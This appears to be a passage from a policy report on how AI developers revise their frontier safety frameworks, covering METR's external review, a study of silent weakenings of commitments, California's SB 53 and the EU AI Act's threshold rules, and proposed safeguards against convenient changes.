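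Outsiders can check only part of METR's work because Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind METR's conclusions. METR had secured the right to disclose whether its conclusions depended on redacted material, so it can at least tell readers where evidence is missing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

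METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, but the companies it evaluates give it access and free use of their models. A reviewer that depends on being invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. METR's findings suggest that it resisted this pressure, though a less established reviewer might find that harder.

The November review came 16 weeks after the date it assessed. By then Anthropic had trained two more internal models. METR could tell the public that the July models might have crossed a threshold, but it had no power to decide whether they had or to require anything of Anthropic while the question was open.

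### Changes that developers leave out of their accounts

Outsiders also need to know what a policy required before the latest revision. Developers usually publish some account of each revision, and Zhu measured how much those accounts leave out.

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. The commitments ranged in strength from "must" to "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold or strength, who had to act, what they would disclose, or what followed from a result.

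The next step was to check whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. Some accounts included only part of this. Microsoft, for example, cut reviews of its framework from every six months to every twelve and described this as "adjusting the update cadence". Such a change counts as silent on the strict reading but not on the lenient one. Zhu calculated the rates from eight of the pairs and left out the other four, which were all revisions by xAI, because xAI published no account of them.

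| Type of material change | Silent on the strict reading | Silent on the lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64% (252 of 392) | 30% (118 of 392) |
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 70% (130 of 187) | 33% (61 of 187) |
| Strengthened | 52% (28 of 54) | 30% (16 of 54) |
| Newly added | 62% (94 of 151) | 27% (41 of 151) |

When revising thresholds, companies often removed numbers. Google had defined one AI research threshold as a substantial acceleration of progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. In the next version, it replaced the figure and dates with "from historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy but, on the strict reading, did not mention 58 of its 86 material changes. One of these was dropping the requirement for full testing after every fourfold increase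 in effective compute.

Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. This figure leaves out 173 added commitments, and including them lowers the share to about 48 percent. Zhu also counted as weakenings 54 mixed changes that made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Leaving those out lowers the 75 percent to 70.

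A version of Claude did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest, changing one. The codes from three fresh runs of the model differed from the resulting codes on 249 rows, which led to another review and a blind recoding by new copies of the model. These checks lowered the strict rate from 67 to 64 percent and the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how much detail a coder expects from an account.

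Zhu wrote the coding rules and was the only person who coded the changes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. Their agreement with the final codes on whether the developer had announced a change was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. All the models came from Anthropic, one of the developers in the study, so coding by independent people would make the results more convincing.

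The best-supported finding is that readers cannot rely on a developer's account of a revision to learn what changed. The evidence that developers say less about weakenings than about other changes is not as strong. The difference is 18 percentage points on the strict reading but only 3 on the lenient one, where chance could easily explain it. Even the larger difference could arise without concealment, because people who describe a revision by its main themes will miss many individual changes and may be keener to write about what they added.

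Some changes do not get a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced the text of version 1.1 of its framework but kept the same version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most advanced ones, but the replacement no longer covered models that would only match them.

### How the law handles revisions

California and the European Union regulate revisions of developers' frameworks, but they make it much harder to change the thresholds in their own laws.

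| Text | Who can change it | Publication or notice | Who can stop the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under California's SB 53 | The developer | New text and a justification within 30 days | Nobody in advance |
| Framework under the European Code of Practice | The developer | Full text and a changelog to the AI Office within five business days | Nobody in advance |
| SB 53's compute threshold | The state legislature | Public bill, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | The governor, by veto, unless legislators override it |
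| The AI Act's compute threshold | The European Commission | Notice to the European Parliament and the Council | Parliament or the Council, normally within three months |

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission changes the threshold by a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers granted by the legislature. It must consult experts from the member states and then notify the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body can block the act within three months or extend that period by another three. The Commission can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and other indicators.

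This procedure protects the threshold from any one company's interests, because any new threshold applies to every provider and two other institutions can reject it. But the procedure is slow, and only the Commission can start it. The threshold is still at its original level, despite calls to update it.

SB 53 gives outsiders much less protection when a developer changes its own framework. The developer has 30 days to publish the new text and its justification, and nobody has to approve either. The wording arguably lets a developer loosen a threshold, release a model under it the next day and publish both documents four weeks later.

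Zhu also argues that California and the Code ask for the wrong information, because a developer can explain why it revised a framework without listing each commitment it changed. Developers made 60 percent of material changes silently in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67 percent in the five completed afterwards. There are too few revisions to show that the law had no effect, but there is no sign that it helped.

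### Safeguards against convenient changes

A threshold has to be changeable because tests saturate and drafters make mistakes. A good procedure lets a developer correct a bad threshold but makes it difficult to move one to suit a particular model.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. A redline, a copy that marks every edit, provides much of this automatically. Anthropic has published one for every revision since version 2.2 except version 3.0, the largest revision. For the change from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's shorter accounts failed to fully identify two of them. But a redline also marks corrected typing errors and does not show which changes matter, so developers should publish both a list and a redline.

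Companies should also keep every old version online. Anthropic's legal compliance framework has a changelog for four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. An itemised list of changes takes very little work compared with testing a model, and it is hard to see a good argument against publishing one, but it does not prevent a bad change.

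A developer could give 30 days' notice before loosening any rule and apply stricter rules immediately. Under this notice period, Anthropic's security change of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 13 June. Anthropic would have had to release Claude Opus 4 with the fuller protection against insiders or delay the release until then.

Developers would argue about which changes count as loosening, and Zhu's 54 mixed changes suggest that this would happen often. The simplest answer is to apply the notice period if any part of a commitment becomes weaker. A developer may need to act faster than the notice period allows, for example if a required safeguard turns out to create a security hole. It could then make a temporary exception, publish the reason and restore the old rule after 30 days unless it had given proper notice of a permanent change.

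Nobody should be able to move a threshold while deciding whether a model has crossed it. It would be better to tie each model to the rules in force when it reached the alert threshold than to freeze all thresholds during testing. The developer could then adopt a new threshold at any time, but only for later models. A complete freeze would be impractical because the leading developers nearly always have some model under test, so they could hardly ever revise their policies.

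For Claude Opus 4.6, this would have kept the old AI research threshold in place while METR reviewed the determination. It would not have stopped Anthropic from using an easier threshold for its next model. A developer that believes the old threshold is faulty could test the first model under both the old and new definitions and publish both results, so that outsiders could see whether the change altered the outcome.

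The strongest protection is to require an outside party's consent before a developer loosens a threshold, but this is also the hardest to arrange. A reviewer chosen by the developer may be lenient in order to be invited back, and a government regulator may lack expertise or come under political pressure. If reviewers are slow, a threshold that everyone knows is wrong could stay in force for months. Developers might also write vaguer thresholds to avoid having to ask for consent later.

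These problems are smaller if the outside reviewer has a narrower task. The reviewer could confirm that the list of changes is complete and state which ones loosen the policy. The developer would need the reviewer's consent only to loosen a threshold whose alert level one of the developer's models has already reached. METR's work in 2026 suggests that outside experts with enough access can do this kind of review within weeks or months. A regulator or a fund paid for by the whole industry could choose the reviewers so that they don't depend on one developer's goodwill.

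A review date is better than an expiry date for a threshold, as it is for provisional safeguards, because the threshold then stays in force if the developer does nothing. Expiry dates are more useful for exceptions. If a developer uses interim measures because its required safeguards are not ready, its permission to do so could end after 90 days. It would then have to restrict or withdraw the model unless it had finished the safeguards.
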